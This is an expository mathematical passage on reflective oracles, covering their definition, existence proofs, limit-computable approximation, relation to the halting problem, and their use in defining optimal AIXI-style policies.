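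Suppose that the only possible outputs are 0 and 1. Let $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ when it uses the oracle $O$. This probability depends on the program's own coin tosses and on any randomness in the oracle's answers. Let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query. The oracle is reflective if, for every $T$ and $x$, there is a cutoff $q$ with

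$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) \;\leq\; q \;\leq\; 1 - \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x)$$

such that

$$O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < q,\\ 0 & \text{if } p > q,\\ \text{any probability} & \text{if } p = q.\end{cases}$$

If $T$ always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds on $q$ are equal, and $q$ is exactly the probability that $T$ outputs 1. An answer of 1 then means that this probability is at least $p$, and 0 means that it is at most $p$. If the probability equals $p$, both statements are true, so either answer is correct. If $T$ sometimes runs forever, the bounds allow a range of values for $q$.

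The definition is circular because the programs' output probabilities depend on the oracle's answers, which in turn depend on those probabilities. It sets a consistency condition on the answers but gives no method for computing them. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies this condition.

### The program that does the opposite

Let $L$ be a program that obtains its own code, by Kleene's recursion theorem, and queries the oracle about itself with threshold $\tfrac12$. It outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls $L$ the "liar" machine.

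Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. Since $L$ always halts, its cutoff is also $1-a$, and we can check each possible value of $a$ against the rule:

| Chance $a$ that the oracle answers 1 | Chance that $L$ outputs 1 | What the rule requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always answer 0 | No |
| Between ½ and 1 | Below ½ | Always answer 0 | No |
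| ½ | ½ | Any answer | Yes |
| Between 0 and ½ | Above ½ | Always answer 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Always answer 1 | No |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. A deterministic oracle has $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, so it cannot be reflective.

Relaxing the rule only for programs that run forever does not make a deterministic oracle possible. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that returns the output of any program that halts and may return either 0 or 1 for a program that runs forever. The program $L$ rules out this oracle too, because $L$ always halts and the oracle would therefore have to return its output.

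The coin can be biased. If $L$ uses the threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, and $L$ then outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

Other queries allow more than one answer probability. Suppose a program asks the same question about itself with threshold $\tfrac12$ but outputs the answer unchanged. Its chance of outputting 1 equals the oracle's chance of answering 1, and *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* notes that this chance can only be 0, ½ or 1. The definition therefore allows more than one reflective oracle. Averaging the answer probabilities of two reflective oracles may give an oracle that is not reflective. For example, averaging 0 and ½ gives ¼, which is not allowed for this query.

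### Every call uses fresh randomness

The oracle answers each call independently, even if the calls contain the same query. A program that sends $L$'s query twice gets two different answers half the time. A program that needs the same answer again can store it.

The random answers must be independent across calls, because a random answer fixed in advance for all calls would not resolve the contradiction. The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes a variant in which a single random draw determines every answer, and each answer must be correct given that draw. If the draw gives the answer 1 to $L$'s query, $L$ is certain to output 0, so the answer is wrong. The variant therefore has to exclude queries that depend on their own answers. When each call uses fresh randomness, one answer gives no information about the next, and the oracle only has to be right about the probability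 that $L$ outputs 1 on a new run.

### Filling in the missing probability

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Its cutoff must lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so every reflective oracle answers 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the answer depends on where the particular oracle sets the cutoff.

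If the cutoff is 0.4, we can treat the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which splits the missing 0.2 equally between the two symbols. This distribution is called the *completion* of the program's output probabilities, and it never gives a symbol less probability than the program does. A cutoff of 0.3 would give all the missing probability to 0, and a cutoff of 0.5 would give it all to 1.

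A program can find the cutoff by binary search, halving the range of possible values with each query:

| Threshold in the query | Answer | The cutoff lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0 | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 0 | 0.375 and 0.40625 |

Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001. If a threshold equals the cutoff, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to the right value. Suppose the cutoff is 0.375, which is also the threshold in the third query. If the oracle answers 1, the range becomes 0.375 to 0.5 and every later answer is 0. If it answers 0, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.375 and every later answer is 1. In both cases the range shrinks towards 0.375. A program with access to the oracle can therefore estimate the completion.

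The search copies the program's code into each query without running the program, so the search finishes on time even if the program would run forever. Simulating the program would be less useful, because the program may itself query the oracle. To add up the probabilities of its possible runs, we would need the exact probability of each random answer, which we cannot learn from any finite number of calls. The search gives correct information about the program only because the oracle is reflective.

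This removes the endless regress in Matching Pennies. Suppose each player is a program that makes ten queries about the other player's code and then chooses heads or tails. Both programs halt, and each estimates the other's probability of playing heads to within 0.001.

A program can also produce a random symbol with exactly the completed probabilities, even though it can only estimate those probabilities. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor do this by tossing a fair coin before each query in the binary search. On heads, the program outputs the answer to that query and stops. On tails, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. With a cutoff of 0.4, the successive answers are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.4. The program stops at the first query with probability ½, at the second with probability ¼, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability

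$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{64} + \tfrac1{128} + \cdots = 0.4.$$

It makes two queries on average and halts with probability 1.

The completion depends on the program's code as well as on its output probabilities. Two programs that never halt both output 1 with probability 0, yet a reflective oracle may give one a cutoff of 0.9 and the other a cutoff of 0.1. We also cannot tell from the cutoff how much probability was missing, because a cutoff of 0.4 fits both our example and a program that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.4.

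The oracle cannot instead report how likely a program is to run forever. *Multibit reflective oracles* argues this using a program that queries the oracle about whether it will run forever, and does so only if the answer is no. That program doesn't rule out an oracle with random answers, but a slightly different one does. It repeatedly queries the oracle about whether it runs forever with probability above ½, and halts at the first yes. If the chance of a yes is positive, the program halts with probability 1, because each query gets a fresh random answer, so the oracle should always answer no. But if the oracle always answers no, the program runs forever and the answer should always be yes, so no oracle can answer consistently, even at random.

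### Versions of the definition

Reflective oracles developed through a series of online posts. jessicata (2015) recounts in *Forum Digest* that an early version always answered 0 to queries about any program that might fail to halt with some possible oracle. *Multibit reflective oracles* instead filled in the missing probability, which made mixtures over all programs much simpler to define.

In the main text of their 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues define reflective oracles only for programs that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. An appendix extends the definition to all programs by giving each one a single cutoff within the allowed range. Programs in the appendix take no separate input, because the input can be part of the program's starting state. The definition used above is the appendix's definition with an explicit input, and Kusum (2026) also uses it in *Solomonoff Induction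 with Reflective Oracles*.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a looser rule for programs with two possible outputs. The oracle must answer 1 if $p < \lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ and 0 if $p > 1 - \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x)$. It may answer at random for every threshold in between, so there does not have to be a single cutoff. In our example, the oracle could toss a fair coin at the threshold 0.5 and always answer 0 at the other thresholds from 0.3 up to 0.5. A binary search starts at 0.5, so it would converge to 0.5 half the time and to 0.3 otherwise. The 2016 paper therefore defines the completed probability of 1 as the average result of the search, which is 0.4 here.

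The two definitions agree about programs that always halt, so both require a fair coin toss for $L$. Wyeth and colleagues say the looser definition makes it slightly easier to prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. However, it is hard to extend to more than two symbols. With two symbols, we can search for the probability of 1 and assign the remaining probability to 0. Three symbols need three probabilities that sum to 1, which unrestricted answers do not guarantee. For example, if a program never halts, separate searches could assign a probability of 0.9 to each symbol.

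Wyeth and colleagues solve this by including a symbol in each query and requiring a cutoff $q_\alpha$ for every symbol $\alpha$, with

$$q_\alpha \geq \lambda_T^O(\alpha \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_\alpha q_\alpha = 1.$$

For example, if a program outputs three symbols with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and otherwise runs forever, the cutoffs could be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With two symbols, this definition is equivalent to the single-cutoff one. Wyeth and colleagues call such oracles *step reflective oracles*, because the answer changes from 1 to 0 in a single step as the threshold rises.

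The typed version handles programs whose outputs have different purposes. An agent should output actions and an environment should output percepts, so the cutoffs for actions must sum to 1, and so must the cutoffs for percepts. The oracle treats an output of the wrong type like a failure to halt. Suppose a policy program outputs *left* with probability 0.5, *right* with probability 0.2 and a percept with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.1. The oracle completes it as a policy by dividing the remaining 0.3 between *left* and *right*. Using a separate oracle for each type would not work directly, because the oracles would have to answer questions about one another.

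### Why stronger deterministic oracles do not close the gap

Kusum explains why keeping the oracle deterministic and making it more powerful fails for prediction. A good universal predictor should do nearly as well as any predictor in a large class on every sequence of zeros and ones. A *dominant mixture* achieves this. It is a member of the class that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. The fraction can depend on the other member but not on the string.

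Without an oracle, the usual class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because no program can list all and only the estimable probability measures. This class has a dominant mixture, but the mixture's conditional probabilities are only limit-computable.

The same problem arises with any deterministic oracle $A$. The class of semimeasures that programs with access to $A$ can approximate from below has a dominant mixture, but no program with access to $A$ can estimate that mixture's conditional probabilities to arbitrary precision. Suppose one could. Another program with access to $A$ could then estimate, to within 0.1, the probability that the next bit is 1, and output 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. The mixture gives each bit of the resulting sequence a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $0.6^n$.

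But a program with access to $A$ generates the sequence, so the class contains a measure that gives it probability 1. The dominant mixture must therefore give every initial part of the sequence at least some fixed probability $c > 0$. This is impossible because $0.6^n$ eventually falls below $c$. Even for $c = 2^{-100}$, this happens by the 136th bit.

We could replace $A$ with its *Turing jump*, a halting oracle for programs that use $A$. Programs with this stronger oracle can estimate the old mixture's probabilities, but they can also generate sequences that the old class did not cover, including the sequence that always does the opposite of what the old mixture predicts. The new class has its own dominant mixture, and by the same argument, programs with the new oracle cannot estimate its probabilities. The same problem arises for each stronger deterministic oracle.

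This is a serious limitation for agents such as AIXI that learn from a mixture of environments. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that such an agent needs more computing power than the environments it considers, so those environments cannot contain other agents as powerful as it is.

A reflective oracle removes the need for this ladder. Completion turns every program into a full probability measure, so a list of programs is also a list of measures. Kusum describes a dominant mixture for the resulting class whose conditional probabilities can be estimated with the same oracle. Kusum then uses this to prove new results about prediction.

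The program designed to do the opposite of the mixture's prediction still exists, but it no longer produces a contradiction. Suppose it queries the oracle about the mixture with threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of the answer. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor show that their reflective-oracle predictor learns to predict this program correctly by giving each bit a probability that approaches ½. A prediction of ½ can be correct because the oracle can answer at random when the mixture's probability is exactly ½, so the program's next bit can be random too. If the oracle were deterministic, the program could always output a definite bit that the mixture considered no more than 60 per cent likely.

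## Do reflective oracles exist, and can an ordinary computer approximate one?

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the theorem gives no way to find one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes an ordinary program whose guesses converge to the answer probabilities of one reflective oracle, although we never know how accurate the current guesses are. That oracle cannot solve the halting problem. There are uncountably many other reflective oracles, and most of them are not limit-computable, so no program can approximate them in this way.

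### Consistency as a fixed point

Any guess about the oracle's answers and the programs' output probabilities determines which values would be consistent with that guess. The existence proof shows that at least one guess is consistent with itself.

It helps to treat a program's input, its tape contents and its current position as part of the program. A program that has run for one step is then simply another program. A guess, or *point*, consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

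- $a(M,p)$ is the chance that the oracle answers 1 to a query about program $M$ with threshold $p$.
- $c(M)$ is a proposed cutoff for $M$, which will become its completed probability of outputting 1.

For each point $(a,c)$, we define a set of points $(a',c')$ that are consistent with it. The new answers must fit the old cutoffs:

$$a'(M,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < c(M),\\ 0 & \text{if } p > c(M),\\ \text{anything from 0 to 1} & \text{if } p = c(M).\end{cases}$$

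The new cutoffs must follow from the old numbers by one step of computation:

| First step of $M$ | Required value of $c'(M)$ |
|---|---|
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Becomes program $N$ | $c(N)$ |
| Tosses a fair coin and becomes $N_1$ or $N_0$ | $\tfrac12 c(N_1) + \tfrac12 c(N_0)$ |
| Queries the oracle about $R$ with threshold $p$, and becomes $N_1$ after the answer 1 or $N_0$ after the answer 0 | $a(R,p)\,c(N_1) + (1-a(R,p))\,c(N_0)$ |

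A fixed point is an oracle that belongs to the set assigned to it. Its answers change from 1 to 0 at the cutoff $c(M)$, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires. We still have to check that $c(M)$ lies in the right range.

For any number of steps $t$, $c(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 within $t$ steps, and $1-c(M)$ is at least the probability that it outputs 0 within $t$ steps. For $t=0$, this holds because both probabilities are 0. For larger $t$, the table makes $c(M)$ an average over the programs that $M$ can become, and the claim already holds for those programs with one step fewer. Letting $t$ grow gives the bounds in the definition.

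### Why there is a fixed point

The proof uses Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. Let $K$ be a non-empty compact convex set in a locally convex topological vector space. Suppose a map with a closed graph assigns to each point of $K$ a non-empty, closed and convex subset of $K$. Then some point of $K$ belongs to the subset assigned to it.

Here $K$ is the set of all points $(a,c)$. It is convex because averaging two lists of numbers between 0 and 1 gives another such list. It is compact because every sequence of points has a subsequence in which each entry of the lists converges.

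Each set of consistent points is nonempty, closed and convex. The rules either fix an entry of $a'$ or $c'$ at a particular number or let it take any value from 0 to 1, and we can choose each entry independently of the others. The set is therefore an infinite product of single points and closed intervals.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that the points $x_n$ converge to $x$, the points $y_n$ converge to $y$, and each $y_n$ is consistent with $x_n$. We need to show that $y$ is consistent with $x$. The rules for cutoffs only add and multiply finitely many entries, so they still hold in the limit. If $p$ is below the cutoff of $M$ in $x$, then it is also below the cutoff of $M$ in $x_n$ for all large $n$. The answer probability in $y_n$ is therefore 1 for all large $n$, so it is also 1 in $y$. The same reasoning works if $p$ is above the cutoff of $M$ in $x$. If $p$ equals that cutoff,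 any answer probability is consistent.

The proof requires that the oracle be allowed to randomise in this last case. The program $L$ does the opposite of what the oracle answers about $L$. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$, the correct answer is 1 if $a$ is below ½ and 0 if $a$ is above ½. A graph of the correct answer against $a$ therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at ½. An answer probability is consistent if the graph meets the diagonal there, because the required probability then equals $a$.

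Permitting every probability at the cutoff gives the graph a vertical segment there, which crosses the diagonal at ½. If the definition instead prescribed a single answer at the cutoff, such as 0, the map would be discontinuous and its graph would jump over the diagonal. Permitting only 0 or 1 would leave the same gap, because the set $\{0,1\}$ is not convex.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to more than two symbols by replacing $c(M)$ with a list of cutoffs, one for each symbol, that sum to 1. An average of such lists also sums to 1, so the rest of the argument hardly changes. In the typed version, each program has one list for actions and another for percepts.

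### Finitely many queries

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it. For some finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that includes such a method. It requires that the programs in the set query the oracle only about members of the set, and that there is a limit on how many calls each program makes.

The proof turns the queries into a game. Each query has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. The player's payoff is the query's threshold $p$ for choosing 0 and, on average, the probability that the query's program outputs 1 for choosing 1. Other players have incentives to copy the main players' probabilities, so that a program calling the oracle repeatedly gets independent answers. With $n$ queries and at most $B$ calls per program, the game has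 $n(2B+1)$ players.

The game for $L$'s query has three players. If the main player chose 1 with probability below ½, $L$ would output 1 with probability above ½. Choosing 1 would then yield more than the threshold, so the main player should always choose it. The reverse holds for probabilities above ½, so the only Nash equilibrium has the main player choosing 1 exactly half the time. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find suitable oracle answers for a finite set of this kind.

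The online post *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* sketches computable oracles for programs with a time limit. The limit must also apply to any program they query the oracle about. Otherwise, a program running out of time could query the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially longer limit, and repeat this until it had the result of an arbitrarily long computation. A commenter notes that the existence proof for these oracles is not yet rigorous.

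### Searching for an oracle with an ordinary program

An oracle for all programs has to answer infinitely many queries. Wyeth and colleagues recall that, after the original proof, it seemed possible that the completions of reflective oracles lay outside the arithmetical hierarchy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, using a search through larger and larger finite pieces of an oracle.

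All possible queries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *$k$-partial oracle* assigns each of the first $k$ queries an answer probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. There are 3 at level $k = 1$ (with the values 0, ½ and 1), 25 at level 2 and 729 at level 3. The 2016 and 2025 papers both say that there are two at level 1, but the proof works for any finite number. At level 10 there are more than $10^{30}$, so the search is a theoretical device.

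The search tests each partial oracle by using it to run programs. The runs are deliberately cautious:

1. Each program runs for at most $k$ steps.
2. If the program makes one of the first $k$ queries, and the partial oracle gives that query the value $v$, the program receives the answer 1 with probability $v-2^{-k}$ and the answer 0 with probability $1-v-2^{-k}$. A negative number here counts as 0. In all remaining cases, the program stops without output.
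3. If the program makes any later query, it stops without output.

These precautions can lower the probability of each output but cannot raise it above its value under any oracle that the partial oracle approximates. A partial oracle is *partially reflective* if it gives each of its $k$ queries the value 1 whenever the query's program outputs 1 with probability above the threshold $p$ in these runs, and the value 0 whenever the program outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. An ordinary program can check this in finite time by running each query's program for $k$ steps on every sequence of $k$ coin tosses.

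A partial oracle at level $k+1$ *extends* one at level $k$ if their values for the first $k$ queries differ by at most $2^{-k-1}$. The search starts with a partially reflective oracle at level 1, looks for a partially reflective extension at level 2, and so on. If a candidate has no such extension, the search backtracks and tries another candidate at an earlier level.

Suppose that $L$'s query is the first on the list. To keep the example short, ignore the limit on the number of steps, which only delays the results. These values pass the test:

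| Level | Possible values | Values that pass for $L$'s query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, ½, 1 | 0, ½, 1 |
| 2 | Multiples of ¼ | ¼, ½, ¾ |
| 3 | Multiples of ⅛ | ⅜, ½, ⅝ |
| 4 | Multiples of 1/16 | 7/16, ½, 9/16 |

For example, if the value at level 2 is 0, $L$ receives the answer 0 with probability ¾ and so outputs 1 with probability ¾. This is above the threshold, so the value should have been 1. A search that tries small values first chooses 0, ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on, a sequence that converges to ½ without backtracking.

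Suppose the second query, also with threshold ½, is about a program that outputs 1 after four steps. At levels 2 and 3, the program has not finished, so every value passes, and the search chooses 0. At level 4, the program outputs 1, and only the value 1 passes. The 0 chosen at level 3 can be extended only to 0 or 1/16, so the search must backtrack. The value 1 at level 4 extends only the value 1 at level 3, which extends only the value 1 at level 2, so the search must return to level 2 and change its choice there.

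If the program took a million steps to halt, the search could keep the wrong value until level 1,000,000. If the program never halted, the search could keep the value 0 forever, and 0 would be an acceptable answer.

### Why the search settles

The search never runs out of candidates, because there is an infinite chain of partially reflective extensions. Rounding any reflective oracle's answer probabilities to the nearest permitted value at each level produces such a chain. If a program's cautious run outputs 1 with probability above $p$, the program also does so with the full oracle, so the full oracle answers 1 with certainty, and rounding does not change this answer. The same reasoning applies to the output 0, so every rounded oracle passes the test. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls its existence proof constructive, but this step relies on the earlier proof that some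 reflective oracle exists.

There are only finitely many candidates at level 1, and the search abandons one only after all its extensions have failed, so it eventually settles on a level-1 candidate. The same then holds for each later level in turn. Once level $k$ has settled, later changes to its values add up to at most $2^{-k-1}+2^{-k-2}+\cdots = 2^{-k}$, so each value converges.

The limit is a reflective oracle. If a program outputs 1 with probability above $p$ when it uses the limiting oracle, its cautious runs also output 1 with probability above $p$ at every deep enough level. The test then forces the value 1 at those levels, so the limiting oracle answers 1. The argument for the output 0 is the same.

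An ordinary program can therefore guess an answer probability by reading it from the deepest partial oracle found so far. These guesses converge, but we do not know when a level has settled, because a program that has not halted yet may still halt. With this oracle, the completions of all programs are limit-computable too. These include the dominant mixture that Kusum studies, so its conditional probabilities are limit-computable, like those of the ordinary universal mixture.

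Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to more than two symbols. Their partial oracles give a value for each combination of query and symbol, and they must pass additional tests:

- For each program, input and symbol, the values never rise as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold has a value strictly between 0 and 1.
- For each program and input, take the highest threshold with the value 1 for each symbol. These thresholds must sum to at most 1.
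- The lowest thresholds with the value 0 must sum to at least 1.

For example, the second test rejects a partial oracle that gives the value 1 to all three symbols at the threshold 0.4, because no three probabilities above 0.4 can sum to 1. As the list of queries grows, each symbol's highest threshold with value 1 and lowest threshold with value 0 converge to its cutoff, so the cutoffs must sum to exactly 1. With two symbols, the same search produces an oracle with a single cutoff for each program and input, which the 2016 search does not guarantee.

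The 2025 version also doubles the safety margin in the cautious runs from $2^{-k-1}$ to $2^{-k}$, the margin used above. This repairs the 2016 paper's lemma that extending a partial oracle never lowers a program's output probabilities. With the smaller margin, changing a value from ½ at level 1 to ¼ at level 2 would lower the chance of the answer 1 from ¼ to ⅛.

### Why it cannot replace a halting oracle

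No ordinary program can estimate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any requested precision. If one could, we could write a program $L^*$ that estimates, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about $L^*$ with threshold ½. $L^*$ then outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise.

Since $L^*$ is deterministic, the oracle must always give the same answer to the query. If the oracle always answers 1, the estimate is at least ⅔, so $L^*$ outputs 0 and the answer should have been 0. If the oracle always answers 0, the estimate is at most ⅓, so $L^*$ outputs 1 and the answer should have been 1. Both cases are contradictory. The original program $L$ avoids this contradiction because it receives only a single random answer and has no access to the probability behind it.

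*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* extends this argument to the halting problem. Suppose some program with access to the limit-computable reflective oracle could decide whether any ordinary program halts, outputting 1 with probability above ½ if it halts and 0 with probability above ½ if it does not. Querying the oracle about this decider with threshold ½ would then give the right answer with certainty, so the reflective oracle could serve as a halting oracle. With a halting oracle, a program can estimate any limit-computable number to any precision, including the reflective oracle's own answer probabilities. We could then build $L^*$ again and reach the same contradiction.

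The paper's formal statement needs a small correction. It requires only that the decider output 1 with probability below ½ when the program it is given does not halt. An ordinary program can do this without an oracle by running the given program and outputting 1 if it halts. The proof works if the decider must output 0 with probability above ½ when the given program does not halt.

Reflective oracles can still solve a problem that ordinary programs cannot, which Scott Aaronson named the *consistent guessing problem*. Given a program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or never halts, the task is to answer 0 or 1. The answer must match the program's output if it has one, and either answer is acceptable if the program never halts. Any reflective oracle solves this with one query at threshold ½. No ordinary program can, because it would separate the computably inseparable sets described earlier.

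The online post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no single program can solve the halting problem with every consistent guesser. A commenter points to a more general explanation, the low basis theorem. An oracle is *low* if an ordinary halting oracle can decide which programs using the low oracle halt. A low oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, an ordinary halting oracle could decide which programs with a halting oracle halt, which is impossible. The theorem states that every infinite computable tree with at most two branches at each point has a low infinite path. The commenter adds that some reflective oracles are also low. This fits the search above, since the partial oracles form a computable tree with finitely many branches at each point.

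### Many reflective oracles, some of them much harder to compute

Many different oracles are reflective, and when agents play a game, the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium they reach. Much of the freedom in this choice comes from programs that never halt. Let $W$ be a program that runs forever on every input without querying the oracle. Any cutoff between 0 and 1 is acceptable for $W$, and we can choose a different one for each input.

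Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find an oracle that satisfies the reflective condition for all other queries. The proof is the fixed-point argument with the chosen answers held constant. Wyeth and colleagues use the same idea to build a reflective oracle that makes any given probability measure computable. For a measure $\mu$ on infinite sequences of zeros and ones, they set $W$'s cutoff on each input $x$ to $\mu(1 \mid x)$. These answers satisfy the reflective condition because $W$ never outputs anything. The resulting oracle is therefore reflective for every query, and it completes $W$ to exactly $\mu$.

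For example, let $\mu$ give probability 1 to the sequence whose $n$th bit records whether program $n$ halts. With the corresponding reflective oracle, a program can solve the halting problem by querying it about $W$ one bit at a time, so this oracle is not limit-computable. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerns limit-computable reflective oracles and rules out any method that works with every reflective oracle.

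Most reflective oracles are not limit-computable. There are uncountably many measures, and each is computable from some reflective oracle. But a single oracle makes only countably many measures computable, because there are only countably many programs. So there must be uncountably many reflective oracles, and only countably many of them can be limit-computable.

Wyeth and colleagues show that a measure $\nu$ is computable from every reflective oracle if an ordinary program can estimate the probability $\nu(x)$ of each finite string $x$. To sample the next symbol after $x$, a program estimates the ratio $\nu(xa)/\nu(x)$ for each symbol $a$. If $\nu(x)=0$, the program may run forever and the oracle may complete it in any way, but this does not matter because $x$ has probability 0.

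Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other measures are computable from every reflective oracle. A standard argument about computable trees suggests that none are. Suppose no ordinary program can estimate $\nu$. Consider each program that might estimate $\nu$ by reading an infinite branch of the tree of partial oracles. If it fails on some branch, either by giving a wrong estimate or by never answering, we can restrict the tree to branches on which it fails in the same way. If it succeeded on every branch, an ordinary program could estimate $\nu$ by exploring the tree until the answers on all surviving branches nearly agreed, contradicting our assumption. After we repeat this for every program, at least one branch remains from which no program can estimate $\nu$. That branch defines a reflective oracle, and each of the oracle's completions can be estimated from the branch, so $\nu$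 is not one of them.

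## How does a reflective oracle produce an optimal policy?

A program can choose between two actions with a single query to a reflective oracle. The query is whether a second program outputs the first action with probability above ½. The second program is designed so that this probability is above ½ if the first action is better and below ½ if it is worse, so the oracle's answer identifies the better action. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may give either answer, but either action is optimal. The same method gives a version of AIXI with an exactly optimal policy. An ordinary program, without the oracle, can compute estimates that converge to that policy's action probabilities.

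### The theorem

Suppose a program can use a reflective oracle to estimate an environment's percept probabilities, and a program can also estimate $\Gamma_t$, the total discount weight from step $t$ onward, for every $t$. Then the environment has an optimal policy that is oracle-computable, meaning that a probabilistic program with access to the same oracle can carry it out. The policy is stochastic in general because the oracle's answers can be random.

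The idea came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* presents two papers from 2015. The first defines rational agents that model their environment as a program with access to a reflective oracle, and the second extends this approach to AIXI. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), the second paper stated the theorem without proving it. The 2016 paper proves it for two actions, and Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to any finite number of actions.

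The condition on $\Gamma_t$ is stronger than being able to estimate each weight. Suppose we reserve a time step for each pair $(n,s)$ and give it the weight $2^{-n}$ if program $n$ halts after exactly $s$ steps, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary program can compute every weight, but the total weight is the sum of $2^{-n}$ over all programs that halt, and estimating that sum would solve the halting problem. A program can estimate $\Gamma_t$ for the usual choices of weights, such as geometric discounting with a rational $\gamma$ or equal weights up to a fixed last step.

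### From values to a probability

A program can estimate the optimal values of the two actions at the current history $h$, $V^*(hA)$ and $V^*(hB)$, by working backwards from a distant step, as it could without an oracle. It may use the oracle to estimate the percept probabilities. Because some of the oracle's answers are random, two runs may produce slightly different estimates, but both are within the requested error.

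Estimates alone cannot settle a tie, so the proof introduces a comparison program $T_{AB}$, which outputs $A$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(V^*(hA) - V^*(hB) + 1\right)$$

and outputs $B$ otherwise. The difference between the values lies between −1 and 1, so this number lies between 0 and 1. It is above ½ if $A$ is better, below ½ if $B$ is better, and exactly ½ if they tie.

One way to build $T_{AB}$ is to have the program toss a fair coin. On heads, it outputs $A$ with probability $V^*(hA)$, and on tails, it outputs $A$ with probability $1 - V^*(hB)$. If $V^*(hA) = 0.70$ and $V^*(hB) = 0.60$, the total probability of $A$ is $\tfrac12(0.70) + \tfrac12(0.40) = 0.55$.

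The program has only estimates of these values, but it can still output $A$ with exactly the right probability. To do something with probability $v$, it reads further coin tosses as the binary digits of a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and improves its estimate of $v$ until it can determine whether $u$ is smaller than $v$. For $v = 0.70$, a first digit of 0 shows that $u$ is at most 0.5, and the digits 1, 1 show that it is at least 0.75. After the digits 1, 0, the program has to continue. It runs forever only if $u$ equals $v$ exactly, which has probability 0. Comparing two action values in this way could run forever, because they are fixed numbers and can easily be equal.

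Since $T_{AB}$ halts with probability 1, its cutoff equals its probability of outputting $A$. The policy queries the oracle about $T_{AB}$ on the history $h$ with threshold ½, counting $A$ as the output 1. It takes $A$ if the answer is 1 and $B$ if the answer is 0.

This policy takes only actions with the highest optimal value, so no single action loses value. For any step $m$, the policy's value at history $h_{<t}$ can differ from the optimum only because of rewards beyond step $m$, which contribute at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$. This bound tends to zero as $m$ grows, so the difference is zero.

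The policy's program copies the history into a query, calls the oracle once and acts on the answer. It never runs $T_{AB}$, the code in the query that searches through possible futures. The policy therefore still works when the remaining discount weight $\Gamma_t$ is zero. $T_{AB}$ might then run forever when dividing by $\Gamma_t$, but the oracle still answers, and every action is optimal because no later reward counts.

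### Three pairs of values

| Value of $A$ | Value of $B$ | Chance that $T_{AB}$ outputs $A$ | Oracle's answer | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Always 1 | $A$ |
| 0.6000001 | 0.6 | 0.50000005 | Always 1 | $A$ |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 or 0, possibly at random | $A$ or $B$ |

The answer in the second row is as reliable as the answer in the first. An agent that instead ran $T_{AB}$ repeatedly and counted the outputs would need about $10^{14}$ runs to reduce the typical sampling error to the size of the difference it was looking for.

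In the two-step example with the coloured light, the first moves tied at 0.40, and changing one reward by $\delta$ made *right* worth $0.40 + \delta/4$. The comparison program then outputs *left* with probability $\tfrac12 - \delta/8$. The oracle's answer makes the agent go right for every positive $\delta$, however small, and left for every negative $\delta$.

### Why the agent need not recognise a tie

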